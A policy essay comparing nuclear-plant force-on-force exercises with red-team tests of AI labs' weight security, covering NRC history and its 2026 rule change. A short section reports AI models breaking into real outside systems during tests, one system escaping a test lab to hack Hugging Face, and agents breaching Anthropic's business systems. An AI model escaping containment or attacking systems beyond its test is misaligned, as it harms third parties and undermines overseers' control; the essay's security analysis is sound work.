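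Insiders are also a larger part of the problem. Nevo gives the example of 50 employees who can read the weights, each of whom the chief executive is 98% sure would never steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, leaving a nearly two-thirds chance that at least one would steal the weights. The 98% figure is illustrative, but the calculation shows why RAND puts so much effort into reducing the number of people with access.

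A red team given an employee's login details can find out how much one dishonest person could steal. It can't easily find out whether a real employee would accept a bribe, and a serious attempt to corrupt or threaten someone would be wrong even as a test. RAND includes occasional integrity tests of staff at SL4, though it says it is unclear how well they predict behaviour. Nuclear exercises avoid this problem by giving the attackers an insider, and a lab could do the same.

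AI labs change faster than nuclear plants. A concrete barrier will probably be in the same place three years later, but at SL3 RAND wants critical security updates installed on staff devices within two days and on production systems within seven. Researchers also keep changing the code that uses the weights. A pass in January may therefore be weak evidence that the system running in June is secure. An exercise every three years would be far too rare. A lab would need continuous smaller tests between full exercises, and another full exercise after any major change to how it stores or runs its models.

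The dummy file also leaves out algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These may be among the things a thief wants most, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have studied how to protect them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who learned the latest methods could skip much of the research behind those gains.

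An upload limit does almost nothing to protect this knowledge, because an important idea, unlike a terabyte of weights, may fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at someone's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such insights, and the experts they consulted rated methods that work through people as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A red team could test this by planting a fictitious research result in one project and seeing who outside the project can learn it. But this would catch only some leaks, and it wouldn't show what a researcher might tell a friend at a conference.

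### Keeping live tests under control

The blanks and lasers used in a nuclear exercise are harmless wherever people point them, but a hacking tool that works in a test works just as well on a server outside it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

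OpenAI had a similar failure in July. One of its systems escaped from a test lab and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ondrejka recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026). Safety controls on the commercial AI services Hugging Face tried then blocked its investigation, so it used a Chinese model instead. A mock attack would be a good time for a lab to check whether its own defensive tools have this problem.

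These tests targeted AI models rather than a lab's defences, but red teams now use AI agents too. The organisers of a mock attack would need to agree in advance which systems may be attacked, check that those systems aren't connected to anyone else's, and keep a reliable way to stop every agent at once. Controllers of nuclear exercises use safety walks and time-outs for similar purposes.

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows what happens when there is no agreement on the aim of a test. The start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty. The agents reached meeting records, details of pay, and internal messages discussing advanced AI models, according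 to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage. In the same report, Anthropic says they did not reach model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models.

Cathedral thinks the result should alarm American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced companies. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the bounty's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies have the same difficulty.

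The 12 hours do not include the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent trying and failing to break into the company's own software. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Whether Anthropic's defence worked depends on what it was meant to protect. The attackers didn't get the weights, although they may not have tried very hard. The internal messages could count as a loss if the defence was also meant to protect research know-how. In a nuclear exercise, the inspectors would have settled this by choosing the target set before the attack.

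## Who runs the test and what a failure leads to

Someone has to choose the target before an attack, which settles what counts as a loss. Someone also has to supply the attackers and act on the result. The NRC and the nuclear industry have argued for almost thirty years about who should do these jobs, and in April 2026 the industry got most of what it wanted.

### The programme that plants kept failing

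From 1991 to 2001 the NRC tested plants under its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE) programme. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them (47%) the mock attackers achieved a simulated meltdown, according to Lyman.

Lyman writes that the NRC provided these attackers. But according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the industry staffed the attacking team with guards and police officers, and the NRC chose the targets. The inspector general is probably right, because the NRC later cited the uneven quality of such teams as its reason for setting standards. If so, 27 plants lost to attackers recruited largely from their own industry, and the choice of targets may have mattered more than who employed the attackers.

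The NRC cancelled OSRE in the summer of 1998 under industry pressure. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the programme, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision, so the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC restored the programme while it reviewed the alternatives.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted plants to run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik dissented again, calling this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman, who campaigned on Orrik's side and so is not a neutral source, says the NRC was about to adopt the plan when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to conduct exercises every three years.

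### One company on both sides

The NRC needed better attackers for the exercises it relaunched in November 2004. Staff said an in-house team would take 40 full-time employees and would not be ready in time. The commissioners instead let the industry form a national team that met NRC standards. Industry executives had resisted a single permanent team because they thought it would become too good and eventually exceed the design basis threat.

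The Nuclear Energy Institute then hired Wackenhut (later G4S), a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The watchdog group POGO called this a "blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman.

Wackenhut's record at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant owned by the Department of Energy, gave some grounds for concern. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the department's inspector general called one set of drills there "tainted and unreliable" because two Wackenhut supervisors had seen computer simulations of the attacks a day early. Investigators also found evidence of cheating over two decades, such as barricades put up before a test.

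The NRC replied that its commissioners had considered the conflict of interest and required Wackenhut to separate its attackers from its guards. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found the company's precautions reasonable and saw no sign of cheating at the three plants it visited. But it concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation, and that the precautions were voluntary promises the NRC could not enforce. It also learned that a plant employee on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute may have leaked the date of an upcoming exercise.

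The NRC had another option, because in June 2003 the Department of Energy had offered to supply both attackers and referees. The inspector general thought the offer viable, but NRC staff did not include it among the five options they gave the commissioners. Even this team would probably have come from a Wackenhut subsidiary, though one that guarded no nuclear power plants. Few organisations can supply people who know how to attack a nuclear site, and those that can may well guard such sites too.

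### What happens to a plant that loses

Plants have done much better since OSRE. The NRC's report to Congress for 2014 lists 23 inspections, each normally with two exercises, and the attackers destroyed a complete target set once. One other exercise was indeterminate because the guard who stopped the attackers was in a position that the plant had planned and practised but left out of its written strategy.

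The NRC's newest annual report covers 33 exercises in 2025. The NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year. Lyman says about 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. That is plausible for most of this period, although none failed in 2020 or 2024.

Plants added guards and barriers after 2001, but the NRC also changed the attackers, the threat they represent and the way it runs the exercises, so the fall from 47% doesn't measure better security alone.

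The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, from green for "very low" significance through white and yellow to red. A licensee must correct the problem behind a green finding, but the NRC then takes no further action. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections and, at the extreme, an order to shut the plant down. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 produced only a green finding, even though an ineffective exercise can mean that the guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown.

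There is a reasonable argument for this leniency, since a clumsy simulation or a badly timed pause may contribute to a loss. The NRC also makes the plant close any serious gap immediately, whatever the colour of the finding. Many plants also add fences, sensors or guards after an exercise, even one they have won. These changes probably improve security more than the grade does. The additions are voluntary at first, but they become binding once the licensee writes them into its security plan.

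### The decision of 2 April 2026

In February 2026, NRC staff recommended that the NRC run two exercises in a single visit every three years, instead of running one and making a separate visit to observe one run by the licensee. Because the attackers, laser gear and military advisers would already be on site, the staff estimated that the second exercise would add only about 32 hours of inspectors' time. The second exercise would also give inspectors another chance if bad weather or a faulty simulation spoiled the first.

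The NRC commissioners rejected that recommendation but accepted most of the others. In their decision memorandum, they kept one exercise per inspection and set out a larger change for the next cycle.

| | Up to 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | Planned from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-run exercises every three years | Two | One | None |
| Licensee-run exercises the NRC observes | One | One | One |
| Who writes the scenario for the main test | NRC | The licensee, if it wishes, with NRC approval | The licensee, with details still to come |
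| Who provides laser gear | NRC | NRC | Probably the licensee |
| How the NRC describes the result | Effective, ineffective or another label | Weaknesses to learn from and correct | Probably the same |

Under the arrangement for 2026 to 2028, the NRC still chooses the target set, the direction of attack and which features of the design basis threat to include. The licensee can then write the scenario, the attackers' detailed plan and the controllers' instructions. NRC staff expect most or all licensees to do so.

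Losing an exercise will no longer be a finding in itself, although inspectors can still issue findings for other deficiencies. The licensee must record and correct its weaknesses, and the NRC will check the corrections during routine inspections. NRC staff estimated that the change would save about two hours of paperwork per case. But the NRC will also stop formally deciding who won, so its annual report to Congress will no longer contain the totals given above.

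The commissioners asked for a transition plan by June 2028 and told staff to "adjust its oversight activities promptly" if performance declines significantly. A decline will be harder to notice without those totals. Later changes may also attract less attention. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that future revisions to the wider inspection programme will generally not need a commission vote. Staff may announce them in internal notes that the NRC does not always publish.

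### Is the change justified?

NRC staff argue that the old labels created a "win or lose" mindset, in which licensees disputed the scenario instead of looking for weaknesses. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, made a similar case in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said licensees know their own buildings better than the NRC does, so their help should make scenarios more realistic. He also said the NRC would still choose the target, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee this after 2028.

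Licensees already write the scenarios for their emergency-preparedness exercises, and the staff used that programme as a model. It fits security exercises less well because an attacker, unlike a fire or a burst pipe, searches for the plant's weakest point, and a licensee has little reason to write a scenario around a weakness that would embarrass it.

The other argument is cost. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the resources needed for the revised security inspections at about half the previous level. By the staff's estimates, more than half of that saving comes from the force-on-force inspections, which would take 48 to 69 hours a year at each site instead of 131. But these inspections were already fairly cheap for the government. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) gives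 a budget of about $3.5 million, including new laser equipment, for a year with 25 planned inspections, or about $140,000 each. That figure may leave out salaries and does leave out what plants spend, but it is much smaller than the $37 million that one licensee told GAO it had spent on improvements after a poor inspection.

Lyman's main objection is that licensees would have a conflict of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison assumes bad faith, but even a licensee acting in good faith can make the test easier through many small choices that each seem reasonable, because it writes the scenario, arranges the attackers and trains the referees. The NRC's safeguards against such conflicts, including its separate attackers and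 standard laser gear, do not cover exercises that licensees run themselves.

Lyman also calls the change "legally dubious". Section 170D requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. The NRC could argue that it conducts the evaluation by watching and judging, even if the licensee runs the exercise. The law also requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest. It lets the agency decide which measures are necessary, but the NRC will find it hard to show that it is mitigating those conflicts if the present safeguards are removed without replacement. The NRC's lawyers had "no legal objection" to the staff's February proposal, but that proposal kept NRC-run exercises, so their opinion does not cover ending them.

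On balance, the case for dropping the labels is stronger than the case for handing over the exercise. A plant can treat a mock attack as a chance to learn even if somebody else designs it. The staff's proposal would have combined the two.

### How much a pass proves

If a site has the same chance p of failing each exercise, and the exercises are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p compatible with those passes at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

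| Passes in a row | Chance of losing could be as high as | Time needed at one exercise every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 years |
| 3 | 63% | 9 years |
| 10 | 26% | 30 years |
| 59 | 5% | 177 years |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A plant that has passed once is probably much better than the limit in the first row, because inspectors also know about its barriers, staff and training. But the pass itself adds little to that knowledge. Real exercises are also not fully independent. Inspectors learn less from three attacks on the same fence than from three attacks by different routes, and the guards may have changed between inspections.

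The NRC can partly overcome this by pooling results from dozens of plants. Two losses in 33 exercises suggest an average failure rate between about 1% and 20%, and OSRE's 27 failures in 57 were clear evidence of a widespread problem. There are too few leading AI labs for the same approach to work. If five labs each passed one test, and all had the same chance of losing, that chance could still be as high as 45%.

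A hacking team that fails to steal a lab's weights can also try again the following month, while an attacker killed at a nuclear plant's fence cannot. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

An exercise is more informative when the defenders lose, because a loss shows that at least one route into the site works. Since a pass rate would therefore tell an AI lab very little, the lab should get the most use from a list of the weaknesses found in a mock attack and a second attempt on the same routes after it has repaired them.

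### Who could test an AI lab

A lab that hires its own red team can choose an easy one, and a commercial team that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could address this by charging each lab a fee and using it to hire the team.

The Wackenhut dispute also suggests that a security company that monitors a lab's network should not lead the mock attack on it, even through a separate division. If the red team uses AI agents, it should probably not rely on a model that the lab supplies, since the lab could know a good deal about how that model attacks. The nuclear industry's old worry that a permanent team would become too skilled is an argument for one here, because real hackers improve too.

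Government red teams have no commercial interest in the result, but they can still give way to political pressure. The NRC's 2026 decision, for example, followed an executive order to reduce burdens on the industry. A law could reduce this risk by stating who must design the attack and supply the attackers, which Section 170D does not do.

Publishing the results is harder with a handful of labs than with dozens of plants. The NRC releases totals and keeps the details secret, but with only four labs, a total would nearly identify the one that failed. A regulator could instead publish, for each lab, the date of the test, the grade of attacker and whether the lab has completed its repairs. Publishing the grade would make it difficult for a lab that had passed only against amateurs to claim it could stop spies. The regulator would keep the successful attack routes confidential.

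Someone also needs the power to stop operations after a serious failure. The NRC has this power over nuclear plants, although no failed exercise since 2018 has come close to making the agency use it. Ordering a lab to halt training or withdraw a product would not protect the weights it has already stored. If there is an open route to those weights, an order to disconnect the affected systems would be more urgent.

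### What the law requires of labs now

The EU has the strictest general rules. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, asks each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, but the company largely decides which others to expect. The code's security measures include red-teaming and outside reviews, but it does not have a government agency design the attack, whereas the NRC has done so for nuclear plants.

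Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A lab could therefore face a serious penalty for poor security without failing a mock attack, or even undergoing one run by the regulator.

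In the United States, no federal law appears to require mock attacks on AI labs, and no agency appears to run them routinely. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, which is closer to requiring a written security plan than to requiring a test of one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab would be well placed to see whether it fixes its weaknesses. But outside testing can mean testing only the model's behavior, so a law based on this outline would need to separately require test attempts to steal the weights.
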